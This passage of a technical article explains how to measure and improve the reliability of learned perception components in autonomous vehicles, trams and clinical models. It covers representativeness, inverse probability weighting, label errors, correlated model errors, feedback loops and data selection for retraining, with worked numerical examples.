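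The calculation treats the operational mix as known, although it is usually an estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports the distance as a range. The method starts with a prior guess, y, at each condition's share and gives it the weight of n₀ observations. If k of n real observations show the condition, its estimated share is (n₀y + k) / (n₀ + n). Because nobody knows the right n₀, the calculation is repeated for a low and a high value.

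For example, suppose a tram expert guesses that 10% of service is in fog, and the operator gives that guess the weight of between 5 and 20 observations. If 2 of 100 randomly chosen clips show fog, the estimate is between 2.4% and 3.3%, depending on the weight. If 200 of 10,000 clips show fog, the estimate is 2.0% for any weight in that range, because the data outweigh the guess. The range of 2.4% to 3.3% reflects only uncertainty about how much to trust the guess. The uncertainty from random sampling is larger, since 2 cases in 100 are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.2% to 7% at 95% confidence.

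Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the method with 1,600 invented test scenarios and five two-level factors, which make 32 combinations. They oversampled difficult conditions, for instance by multiplying the weight of bad weather by 1.4. The resulting distance was only 0.0011 to 0.0045, and they call the set highly representative.

That result is not reassuring, because applying the stated multipliers to the stated real-world frequencies gives a distance of about 0.11. The published figures are so small apparently because the example used the test set's own 1,600 counts as its observations of the real world, and so compared the set almost with itself. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge the general danger that the test set and reference often come from the same limited data and share its biases. A tram operator would make the same mistake if it judged its braking clips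 against a reference compiled from braking clips.

### Correcting for the recording rule

An operator that knows how likely the recorder was to keep each event can estimate how many events happened. Suppose the recorder keeps an event with probability p. The operator gives the event a weight of 1/p if it was kept and 0 if it was lost, so on average the event contributes p × 1/p = 1. The weights of all the kept events therefore add up, on average, to the true number of events. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. It requires p to be known and above zero for every event.

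In the invented fleet, the operator runs a trial detector on a year's archive, and people search the footage for obstacles it missed. They find 300 misses in the braking clips and 3 in the random sample. The recorder kept every hard braking, so each of the 300 counts as one miss. It kept 1% of the remaining time, so each of the 3 counts as 100 misses, 99 of which the recorder presumably discarded. The estimated total is 300 + 3/0.01 = 600 misses in 300,000 hours of service.

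| Method | Calculation | Misses per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 600 misses in 300,000 hours | 2 |
| Pooled without weights | 303 misses in 3,033 hours of footage | About 100 |
| Braking clips alone | 300 misses in 300,000 hours | 1 |

Pooling overstates the rate fiftyfold because the seconds around hard braking make up about 1% of the footage but only 0.01% of service. Using the braking clips alone understates it by half because it leaves out every missed obstacle for which the driver did not brake hard, including the man in dark clothes.

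The weighted figure is still uncertain because half of it rests on three cases. For rare and independent events, the Poisson distribution describes how a count varies by chance. With 3 misses in the sample, the 95% interval for the expected number is about 0.6 to 8.8. Multiplying by 100 and adding the 300 gives a total for the year of roughly 360 to 1,180. A 10% sample would probably have contained about 30 misses and narrowed the range to around 500 to 730, but people would have had to search 30,000 hours of video instead of 3,000.

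The actual recording probability can also differ from the one in the manual. The tram with eight braking clips instead of the expected 60 had a recording probability of about 13%, so each surviving clip would need a weight of 7.5. This weighting is valid only if the recorder lost clips at random. If it failed in cold weather, the eight clips all come from milder days, and the weights would count mild-weather scenes extra times in place of the missing icy ones.

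### The price of weighting

The same technique can correct a dataset with the wrong mix of conditions. In the 1,000 test frames, each of the 100 night frames gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each of the 900 day frames gets a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Suppose every frame contains one pedestrian, and the detector misses 5% of them by day and 20% at night. The unweighted miss rate is 6.5%, but the rate weighted to match the real mix is 9.5%.

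Weighting makes the result less precise, because a few frames now have a large influence. The effective sample size expresses the loss as the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights for the 1,000 frames add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,444, so the effective size is about 692. With only 10 night frames, each would need a weight of 30, and the effective size would fall to about 105. The 303 recorded misses have an effective size of about 12 because three of them carry a weight of 100 each.

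The formula also assumes independent cases, and video frames are rarely independent. If the 100 night frames came from five clips of 20 frames each, they would show only five scenes. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per clip and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same clip. With a correlation of 0.5, the 100 frames would provide about as much information as ten independent frames. The operator would learn more from one frame in each of 20 clips than from 20 frames of one clip.

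### Conditions that were never recorded

If the recorder had no chance of capturing a condition, p is zero and the weight 1/p is undefined. Weighting only changes how much each recorded case counts, so reweighting recordings from clear nights cannot show how a detector performs in fog.

Sahu and Carlan's railway example gives an idea of how much a model's performance can change in a condition missing from the recordings. They trained a model to mark the track in images and scored it by how closely the marked areas overlapped with the correct ones. It scored 57.7% on 1,000 test images and 43.9% after they added artificial fog to every image. They could not have predicted this drop by reweighting the sunny, rainy and cloudy images. Real fog may have a larger or smaller effect, which can only be measured with recordings made in fog.

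The same problem can occur in a cell that contains recordings. Giving night frames a weight of 3 relies on the recorded nights resembling the unrecorded ones. If all the recorded nights came from lit streets, the weighted result would describe only lit streets, despite the "night" label. The operator can add a label for street lighting, but differences that nobody has thought of will remain unlabelled.

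The operator then has to collect the missing data, find other evidence, or exclude the condition from the approved operation. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which examines the obstacles to certifying learned components, calls for limits on a model's use where its operating conditions are not fully known.

### Can representativeness be shown at all?

The white paper argues that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. It considers representativeness uncertain at best, and perhaps impossible, for image classification in an open environment, because pixels are not organised by meaningful characteristics. It describes narrow tasks as more promising. In a collection of nearly 90,000 mammograms, for example, every image shows the same part of the body, and most of the variation comes from factors that doctors can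 name, such as age and genetics. The paper also acknowledges that engineers can sometimes detect that a dataset is unrepresentative, even when they cannot prove that a dataset is representative.

The argument is strong against an archive that consists only of triggered clips, but it overstates the problem for a random sample. A pollster can calculate how far a random sample is likely to be from the truth without knowing how the country will vote. Similarly, the tram operator can use its 1% sample to make statements with known error margins about the year it covers, including about features that nobody tagged at the time. The white paper lists random sampling among the methods for building a sample that reflects a population. However, no sample of past data can show whether the next year will be similar.

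Other approaches aim to make the operational distribution explicit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) adds probabilities to an ontology, a structured list of the things in an environment and their properties. Engineers can then compare the training data's statistics with this model, or use the model to draw a balanced list of scenes. The comparison is useful only if the probabilities are accurate. If experts guessed them, a close match shows only that the training data agrees with those guesses.

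*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) proposes a two-stage test and applies it to neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. The first stage divides the operating conditions into cells and checks that the cells contain enough data. The second calculates how far the mix of data departs from the intended one, using measures that do not grow with the size of the dataset. The usual statistical check, the chi-squared test, proved unusable on the study's large simulated datasets.

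For example, if 30.5% of a dataset shows night scenes instead of the expected 30%, the chi-squared statistic is about 0.1 for 1,000 frames and about 119 for a million. The usual limit is 3.84, so only the larger dataset fails the test, even though the difference is equally trivial in both. Cramér's V, one of the study's two replacements for chi-squared, is about 0.01 in both cases.

These methods compare conditions that people name, such as rain, night or traffic. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes the distribution of such conditions from the distribution of the sensor data that a network receives. Two datasets with the same shares of rain and night can differ in how wet rails reflect the headlights, and a detector may respond to the reflections. A match on the named conditions is therefore necessary evidence, but it doesn't resolve the white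 paper's concern that the pixel distributions may still differ.

People also disagree about which data have to be representative. Some members of the white paper's working group wanted to require this only of the test set, but the idea was very controversial. Opponents feared that developers would discover weak training data too late and that one layer of checking would disappear. The University of York's guidance for robots and autonomous systems, *Sufficiency of training data*, asks for training data that are "sufficiently representative", which leaves each project to decide what is sufficient. *Coverage-Driven Verification* likewise has no thresholds tied to safety yet, and calls for tighter tolerances on the conditions that matter most.

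An operator can use the total variation distance to set such a tolerance. When a test set has the wrong mix, the error in its unweighted miss rate cannot exceed the distance multiplied by the gap between the miss rates in the best and worst conditions. For the 1,000 frames, the distance is 0.2 and the gap between day and night is 15 percentage points, so the error can be at most 3 points, which is the difference between 6.5% and 9.5%. An operator that could tolerate an error of only 1 point would need a distance below about 0.07. To calculate this limit, the operator must already have recorded enough of the worst condition to measure its miss rate.

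## Establishing the correct answer for each recording

The tram operator's estimate of 600 missed obstacles a year assumes that the reviewers who searched the footage judged every case correctly. If one of the three misses in the random sample was a shadow that a reviewer mistook for a person, the estimate is 100 too high.

A log mostly contains what the equipment reported and what people did, so the operator can't look up the correct answers in it. The tram's recorder shows that the driver braked hard, but not whether anyone was on the track. The driver may have braked for a child, a late signal or a shadow.

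Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, measured how wrong such a log can be. They studied lane-keeping assistance, which steers a car using a camera's view of the lane markings and displays whether it has detected them. Their data covered 39,800 seconds of mostly difficult driving in 13 car models, with a second, independent camera system on the windscreen. In half of the periods when the second system's confidence was low for at least two seconds, the car's display stayed on "detected" throughout. An engineer who used the display as ground truth would have labelled all those periods as good.

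The drivers' actions were no better as labels, because drivers who steered strongly were mostly following bends in the road, not correcting the system. Strong steering followed a "not detected" report 1.65 times as often as a "detected" one, but when the team accounted for the bends, the ratio fell to 0.83 and was no longer statistically significant.

### Human review

The usual alternative is to have people look at the recordings. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) rechecked the pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used set of street scenes, and found that at least 18% of the labels were missing or inaccurate. A larger study, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), covered four well-known datasets. Experts counted every visible object in a sample of images and found that the original annotators had omitted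 between 11% and 42% of the objects, depending on the dataset. The 42% figure, for KITTI, includes objects in areas that the annotators had deliberately left unlabelled.

The team then labelled the images again. Annotators marked possible objects in three rounds, each time adding what earlier rounds had missed. Other annotators drew boxes, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained. After this process, 4% to 12% of visible objects still had no label.

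Most of the errors were omissions, and many of the omitted objects were small. In KITTI, the new labels revealed 22,710 missing boxes, but only 961 were at least 40 pixels high and had strong agreement among annotators. Missing small objects still matters for trams, because a person far down the track looks small and a tram needs a long distance to stop.

Annotators also tended to accept the class that the interface proposed for an object in doubtful cases. The effect was clear for some everyday photographs and weak or absent for KITTI. The tram operator should therefore hide the detector's output from reviewers until they have given their own answer.

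People also disagree about positions. For *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021), 12 experienced labellers drew boxes in laser-scanner recordings, producing three sets of labels for each recording. Their boxes overlapped less than the researchers had expected. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) compared manual labels with a vehicle of known size and precisely measured position, and the labels did not match it perfectly. A small error in a box hardly matters for deciding whether to brake, but marking a child's first appearance in the wrong frame changes the measured reaction time.

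Adding reviewers reduces some of these errors but takes more work. In the 2025 study, drawing a box took an average of 44 seconds of human work, and having 11 people judge whether it contained a pedestrian took another 38 seconds. Software that flags suspicious labels can reduce the work, since people then check only the flagged boxes. However, even the best methods in the study missed up to 66% of the label errors.

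### When the labels are worse than the detector

A labeller who is right 99% of the time may be far too inaccurate to score a good detector. Suppose the detector misses a person in 1 of 1,000 frames, and the labeller marks a person who isn't there in about ten others. The detector correctly reports a clear track in those ten frames, but is scored as missing a person in each.

The operator therefore counts about 11 misses, only one of which is real. The measured miss rate is 1.1% of frames instead of 0.1%. Labelling more frames doesn't help, because false misses and real ones increase together.

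Rechecking the 11 disputed frames would take little effort and remove most of the false misses. But if the labeller overlooks the same person as the detector, the two agree, and nobody looks at the frame again. Checking only disagreements therefore leaves in place the errors that make the detector look better than it is. The operator also needs a fresh review of randomly chosen frames on which the two agreed. That review has to be large, because finding no shared miss in 3,000 independent frames would show, at 95% confidence, only that such misses occur in fewer than about 1 frame in 1,000.

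### Offline models that can look ahead

A detector on a tram must decide within a fraction of a second, using only what the camera has recorded so far. An offline model, which labels recordings afterwards, can be much larger and slower, and can use later frames. It can find the boy after he has stepped out from behind the van, then track him back to the first frame in which the top of his head is visible.

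One such model, in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, produced boxes about as accurate as human ones. *DetZero* (2023) trained a smaller detector with human labels for a tenth of the recordings and automatic labels for the rest. For pedestrians, this detector scored higher than one trained entirely on human labels.

The automatic labels nevertheless contained fewer pedestrians than the human ones, because the offline model had left out difficult cases such as distant people. As a result, the smaller detector raised fewer false alarms, but it may also have learned to ignore people far away, which a higher average score would not reveal.

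Errors like these are hard to find by hand. Abbaspour and colleagues note that human review of automatic labels is slow because nobody can predict where the mistakes will be, and they use other models to check the labels. But the labelling model, the checking models and the detector may all fail on the same images.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested how often separate networks make mistakes together. They trained networks on simple image-recognition tasks and varied the training data, the architecture and the starting values. Even between the most diverse networks, errors had a correlation of nearly 0.60, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide.

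The effect on a test score is easy to calculate. Suppose 10,000 people appear on the track, and the detector and the offline model each miss 1% of them. If p is that miss rate and ρ the correlation, the share of people whom both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation of errors | Missed by the detector | Also missed by the offline model | Misses the operator can see | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
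| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 0.99% |
| 0.6 | 100 | about 60 | about 40 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, the detector gets a perfect score although it missed 100 people. Street scenes are very different from the study's small images, so the correlation for a tram could be higher or lower than 0.6. An offline model trained on the same braking clips as the detector would be a poor choice, since neither would have learned from people that drivers didn't notice.

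A labelling model that uses different information from the component should make fewer of the same mistakes. The drone project uses views from above to label what a laser scanner recorded on the ground. A tram operator could temporarily fit a few trams with laser scanners. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, giving the networks different views of the same object reduced the correlation between their errors more effectively than other methods, but the errors were still far from independent.

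### Agreement between independent sensors

If a vehicle has several sensors, engineers can estimate the sensors' error rates from how often they agree, without labelling any data. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), a German paper on verifying the perception of automated vehicles, describes such a method.

In a simplified example with no false alarms, a camera detects 90 people, a radar detects 80, and both detect 72 of the same people. The camera therefore detects 72 of the radar's 80, or 90%. If the two sensors fail independently, the camera also detects 90% of everyone present, so there are 100 people. Together the sensors detect 98 people, so neither detects the other two.

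Suppose that 20 more people stood where neither sensor could detect them. The counts would not change, so the calculation would still give 100 people and a camera detection rate of 90%. The true figures would be 120 and 75%. The sensors' agreement contains no information about people whom both always miss.

Real sensors also report objects that do not exist. The full method therefore treats the presence of an object as unknown and calculates how likely each pattern of detections is:

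P(pattern) = π × P(pattern if an object is present) + (1 − π) × P(pattern if none is present)

Here π is the share of moments when an object is present. If the errors are independent, each of the other probabilities is a product of the individual sensors' rates. Three sensors can produce eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to one, so the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: π, three detection rates and three false-alarm rates. The data are just sufficient to estimate these, but not to estimate how strongly the errors are correlated as well. Berk and colleagues stress that the method gives correct results only if the model describes this dependence adequately.

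Tests on real data have given mixed results. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) compared estimates for five sensors with labels based on a high-resolution laser scanner and human review. The estimates had the right order of magnitude. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) produced estimates close to the true rates on another dataset, but the results were not robust to changes in the method's settings, and an engineer without ground truth would not know which settings to trust.

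Yang and colleagues applied the same kind of model to lane-keeping, using the car's display, the second camera system and the driver's steering as three imperfect signals. They estimated that the display reported only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive. When they assumed various degrees of correlation between the errors of the display and the second camera, the estimate fell to between 39% and 45%, because the original calculation had counted some shared errors as accuracy.

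Shared errors often come from the scene. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) treats the driving scenario as a common cause of errors across sensors and estimates performance separately for each scenario. A tram operator could calculate one set of error rates for fog and another for clear weather. This removes the correlation that fog causes, but not correlation from unrecorded causes.

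### Letting later events decide

Sometimes the correct answer becomes clear with time. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a procedure for a safety monitor in an automated car. The monitor either allows each movement the car plans or intervenes.

1. The car logs each decision with the monitor's version, the inputs it received and the operating conditions.
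2. If neither the decision nor a later intervention changed the events needed to judge it, reviewers apply a rule fixed in advance to what happened next.
3. If the monitor intervened, reviewers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention.
4. The assessor selects the decisions from the conditions under study, here a dry urban junction with traffic lights, by day, at 10 to 15 metres per second.

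They illustrate the result with an invented log. In the version below, "observed" means that later events established the correct answer, and "reconstructed" means that reviewers had to work out what would have happened if a different action had been taken.

| Decision | Speed (m/s) | Distance to object (m) | Monitor's output | Correct output | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 14.9 | 24.6 | Allow | Allow | Observed | Correct |
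| 418 | 15.1 | 23.9 | Intervene | Intervene | Reconstructed | Correct, but outside the speed range |
| 419 | 14.9 | 23.1 | Intervene | Intervene | Reconstructed | Correct |
| 420 | 14.8 | 22.4 | Intervene | Allow | Reconstructed | False alarm |
| 421 | 14.6 | 21.6 | Allow | Allow | Observed | Correct |
| 422 | 14.5 | 20.9 | Allow | Intervene | Observed | Miss |

The second step is hard to apply when an intervention may have changed the outcome. The distances and closing speeds imply that the decisions are about 0.1 seconds apart, so the monitor intervened almost immediately after allowing the movement in decision 417. The "observed" answer for 417 is valid only if that intervention didn't affect the events used to judge it. The same applies when a human intervenes. If a tram's detector reports a clear track and the driver brakes in time to avoid hitting a child, the safe outcome doesn't show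 that the detector was right.

The rule also determines what counts as a failure. The man in dark clothes stepped off the track just before the tram passed. A detector that reported a clear track was correct under a rule that counts only collisions, but failed under one that counts anyone on the track within stopping distance.

In Salako and Muhammad's example, the complete log has 50,000 decisions in the chosen conditions, with two false alarms and two misses. They say that their calculation of the monitor's reliability does not model uncertainty in the labels, so it treats every label as correct. With so few failures, even rare labelling errors matter a great deal. A reviewer who was wrong once in 10,000 decisions would add about five false failures to the four real ones.

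A tram operator can avoid many of the reconstructions by asking only whether a person was on the track. The video up to the moment of braking shows this, whatever happened afterwards. Reconstruction is needed only to determine whether the tram would have hit that person. Knowing that a person was there is enough to score a detector's perception, but not to show how many injuries its braking prevented.

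### When a correct warning looks false

Doctors often cannot choose the simpler question, because what they want to predict has not happened yet. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model warns that a patient's blood pressure is likely to become dangerously low within six hours. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays normal. The record then shows a warning followed by normal blood pressure, as it would after a false alarm.

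This is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change the data later used to judge or retrain it. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model appears. Retraining on these records can then undo the benefit. For example, suppose that 60 of 100 similar patients would develop low blood pressure without treatment, that treatment prevents half of these cases, and that the model warns when the predicted risk is at least 50%. Clinicians treat every patient with a warning and nobody else.

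| Model in use | Predicted risk | Warning and treatment | Patients who develop low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | Yes | 30 of 100 |
| Retrained on the treated patients | 30% | No | 60 of 100 |
| Retrained again on the untreated patients | 60% | Yes | 30 of 100 |

After the first retraining, the model fits the data correctly, since 30% of the recorded patients did develop low blood pressure. But it has learned the risk with treatment, and the hospital uses it to decide who needs treatment, which depends on the risk without it. In this example, the mistake harms 30 more patients in every 100 before the next retraining corrects it. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) warn in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that updating a model on such data can remove useful signals.

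The loop is difficult to recognise. Davis and colleagues followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. In the last year of the study, fewer patients may have returned than the model predicted, which could mean that care had improved or that the model had become less accurate. The hospital's records, which supplied the outcome labels, could also miss readmissions to other hospitals.

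A loop can also make a wrong prediction look right. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model used to decide who is offered ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital's limit is 10%, so the patient doesn't receive ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. Even if ECMO has improved enough to save these patients, the records will never show the improvement, because none of them receive the treatment.

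### Breaking the loop

A hospital should at least record each warning, who saw it, what they did and when. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that if clinicians nearly always follow a model's advice, a fall in its apparent accuracy may be a sign of success. On the tram, the brake commands stored with the video would show whether the driver or the detector braked first. These records show that someone or something intervened, but not what would have happened otherwise.

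To find that out, a hospital can withhold the warnings for a period or in some places. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which wards or hospitals use the model, then compare the patients' outcomes. The comparison is fair because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, but the trial can be costly, take years and finish after the model is out of date. Patients on the same ward also tend to resemble each other, so the analysis needs the same correction as for frames from one video clip. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.02, the correction divides the effective number of patients by about three.

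Withholding warnings can also harm people. In the sepsis example, it would lead to 30 additional cases of low blood pressure per 100 high-risk patients. A trial is easiest to justify before anyone knows whether the model helps. For the tram operator, that is before release, when it can leave braking to the drivers as it does now. Once there is good evidence that automatic braking prevents injuries, switching it off to collect cleaner data would be hard to defend.

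Causal adjustment is an attempt to answer the same question from existing records. The model estimates the outcome under a specified treatment, or under none, rather than under whatever care a patient receives. One technique is inverse probability weighting, which also corrected for the tram's recording rule. If clinicians treated 90 of 100 patients who had a warning, each of the ten untreated patients gets a weight of 10. If six of the ten develop low blood pressure, the estimated risk without treatment is 60%.

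With only ten patients, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 88%. The estimate also assumes that the records contain every important reason for treating or not treating someone. If clinicians left the ten patients untreated because they looked well, but didn't record this, the ten would have a lower risk than the others and the estimate would be too low. If clinicians treated everyone with a warning, there would be no untreated patients to weight. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend choosing between these methods case by case, since none works everywhere.

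One advantage of the tram operator's existing archive is that the new detector did not influence the events in it, although the drivers did. After release, the log will contain cases where the detector braked for a child and no collision followed. A retraining program that used collisions as labels would treat these cases as false alarms. The operator should therefore mark every new clip in which the detector affected the braking, and have people label what was on the track before anyone uses the clip for retraining.

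## Choosing recordings and retraining the component

The tram operator cannot label its whole archive. The random sample alone is 3,000 hours long, or 162 million frames at 15 frames a second. Penquitt and colleagues measured 44 seconds per box. At that rate, if one frame in ten showed a single person, drawing the boxes would take about 200,000 hours. Most of those people would be standing on a pavement in daylight, where the detector probably already finds them.

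### Why more data can add little

While a tram waits at a red light, each frame is almost a copy of the one before. *BLUE* (2026), a project on driving models, thins out such stretches by comparing the lists of numbers that a network computes from neighbouring frames. For two lists a and b, it calculates the cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the numbers in both lists have the same proportions. The program treats neighbouring frames with a result of at least 0.99 as one redundant stretch, and keeps about √L frames from a stretch of L. It would keep 18 of the 300 frames from a 20-second wait. This step removed about 15% of the project's training frames.

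Separate recordings can also repeat each other. In *Are All Data Necessary?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how much of nuPlan, a large driving dataset, they could leave out when training a path-planning model. They divided the space around the car into grid cells and calculated the share p of all recorded path points in each cell. From these shares they computed the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when the paths spread over many cells and low when nearly all lead straight ahead. Their program then kept the samples that raised the entropy most.

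Dropping 40% of a million samples in this way left the driving score at 84.5, compared with 84.2 for the full set. Dropping 40% at random lowered it to 78.0. The scores are noisy, since dropping 30% at random gave a lower score (74.7) than dropping 40%. Liu and colleagues had also shrunk the model to 300,000 parameters, and a larger one might have learned something from the discarded samples. The method would suit a tram poorly because a tram's path is the same whether or not a child is standing beside the rails. The operator would have to measure variety in the images instead.

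Even without duplicates, a detector gains little from more recordings of common scenes, such as empty streets. *World Engine* (2026) describes a planner trained first on ordinary driving and then on simulated variations of logged scenes in which it had failed. The second stage improved the planner's performance on rare, dangerous scenes much more than doubling the ordinary data did. Because this stage combined choosing scenes with creating variations of them, the result doesn't show how much choosing alone would help.

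### The retraining cycle

Developers often call the repeated process a data flywheel. For the tram, one round would go as follows.

1. Engineers run the current detector on recordings and collect its errors and the cases in which it was unsure. *RefineDrive* (2026) automates this for a driving model by simulating its planned paths and keeping those that cause a collision or leave the road.
2. They search the archive for recordings similar to each error. The pipeline that Abbaspour and colleagues describe can filter by tags, by map data and by how well an image matches a typed description.
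3. People label the selected recordings and correct any old labels that contributed to the error.
4. Engineers retrain the detector on the new recordings mixed with older ones. Without the older ones, a network can forget what it had learned.
5. They compare the new version with the old one in every condition, including those that had no errors to fix.
6. If the losses stay within limits set beforehand, the operator releases the new version, whose errors start the next round.

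Suppose the detector found the boy behind the van half a second too late. One clip is too little to retrain on, so the operator would search its recordings for other people stepping out from behind vehicles. It would also need clips of parked vans with nobody behind them, or the retrained detector might trigger braking for vans alone.

### Scoring recordings before anyone labels them

Ideally, the operator would label the recordings that improve the detector most. *DriveFoundry* (2026) defines the expected gain from labelling a recording as

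gain = E[J(model retrained with it) − J(current model)]

where J is driving performance and E is the average over possible outcomes. Nobody can calculate this gain without retraining, so developers rank recordings by more convenient scores.

Early methods scored each frame by the model's uncertainty, again measured as an entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. If a detector puts the chance of a person at 50%, the frame scores 1, and if it puts the chance at 1% or 99%, the frame scores 0.08. The score is therefore low even when the model is confidently wrong. If the detector is 99% sure that the track is clear, the frame with the man in dark clothes ranks as low as one with nobody in it.

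Another method is to train several detectors and score each frame by the variance of their outputs. Outputs of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 have a variance of about 0.13, and such high variance suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Three outputs of 0.5 have no variance, although each is uncertain, and may just mean that the picture is blurred. But the variance is also low when the detectors make the same mistake, and Gottschalk and colleagues found strongly correlated errors even in diverse networks.

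Similarity search starts from a known failure. A program calculates the cosine similarity between the failed frame and every stored frame, and people review the closest matches. A distant child fills few pixels, so a search with the whole frame may return frames of the same street in the same weather. Searching with only the part of the frame that shows the child should work better.

Other methods aim for balance. Coreset selection repeatedly adds the recording that differs most from everything chosen so far, which finds unusual scenes but also favours corrupted images. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, set quotas from a table of failure rates that they update after every round:

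share of new data for a condition = its failure rate / sum of the failure rates of all conditions

A small minimum rate ensures that every condition gets some clips. With the tram detector's miss rates of 5% by day and 20% at night, 80% of the new clips would come from night recordings.

A high failure rate does not show that more data will help. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, therefore estimate how quickly each group of recordings stops being useful. Their method, MOSAIC, adds small amounts from each group in trial runs and fits the curve

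gain from n clips = a × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

where a is the most that the group can contribute and τ determines how soon the gain levels off. The program then adds one clip at a time from the group with the largest expected next gain. Suppose night clips have a = 4 and τ = 500, and rain clips have a = 10 and τ = 3,000. The first night clip adds about 0.008 points and the first rain clip about 0.003. After roughly 440 night clips, the next one adds no more than a rain clip would, and the program starts to take both.

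### Measured gains over random selection

Dimlioglu and colleagues compared several methods for choosing clips with random choice. They started with a planner trained on 1,000 ten-second clips from OpenScene, a public driving dataset, and added clips from a pool of 31,539. The planner scored 72.0 before they added clips, on a scale that combines nine measures, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area.

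| Selection method | 250 clips added | 1,000 clips added | 4,000 clips added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.8 | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| Uncertainty | 70.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 |
| Coreset | 76.3 | 80.5 | 83.6 |
| MOSAIC | 77.4 | 81.7 | 84.3 |

Coreset selection needed about 1,000 clips to match 4,000 random ones, and MOSAIC needed about 720. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing varied clips, which an operator can do without MOSAIC's trial runs. Selecting clips by uncertainty did worse than random selection at every budget in the table, and the planner scored lower after training on the first 250 of these clips than it had at the start. Perhaps the uncertain clips were too similar to each other or too ambiguous to learn from.

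The advantage was smaller on a second dataset, Navtrain, whose creators had already removed many trivial scenes. After 1,600 clips were added, MOSAIC scored 90.2 and random choice scored 88.6. With clips grouped by scene description, MOSAIC needed 2,400 clips to match training on the whole pool of 4,141. Choosing the clips with the worst current scores did about as well as MOSAIC up to 800 clips and then fell behind, so it seems reasonable to start with known failures when only a few clips can be added.

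These budgets are measured in clips, but the tram operator's main cost is labelling time, and a crowded street takes longer to label than an empty one. The best method can also change with the budget. *IDEAL-M3D* (2025), a study of image selection for 3D detection, notes that the ranking of methods often changes as the number of labels grows.

Luo and colleagues tested their quotas on a danger much like that of the boy and the van. They inserted parked vehicles and emerging pedestrians into computer reconstructions of real streets, then retrained a driving model on the resulting scenes. After equal amounts of training, 75.1% of the model's predictions avoided the pedestrian when the quotas were based on the latest failure rates, compared with 72.3% when the quotas stayed fixed after the first round and about 69% with equal quotas or random choice. Their program selected which scenes to create,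 whereas an operator searching an archive can only choose among scenes that occurred.

### Waymo's critic

The robotaxi company Waymo applies the cycle to driverless trips. According to the company's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a model called the Critic searches the logs for poor driving. Waymo generates a better manoeuvre for each flagged event and trains its driving model on that instead of on what the car did. It then tests the new version in a simulator, checks the fix with the Critic, and releases the version only if a safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

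According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), the Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions in simulation. Riders and local communities also report problems. Automatic labelling programs sort the relevant recordings before retraining.

Outsiders can compare this description with published methods but cannot check how well Waymo's version works. Neither post reports how often the Critic misses poor driving or flags good driving, or how much any round of retraining improved the car. These figures matter because the Critic, the simulator and the driving model all derive from one underlying model. If that model tends to miss cyclists in the dark, the car may pass one too closely and the Critic may not flag it. Waymo acknowledges that without a good Critic the driving model risks "grading its own homework", and says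 that human experts also take part in release decisions.

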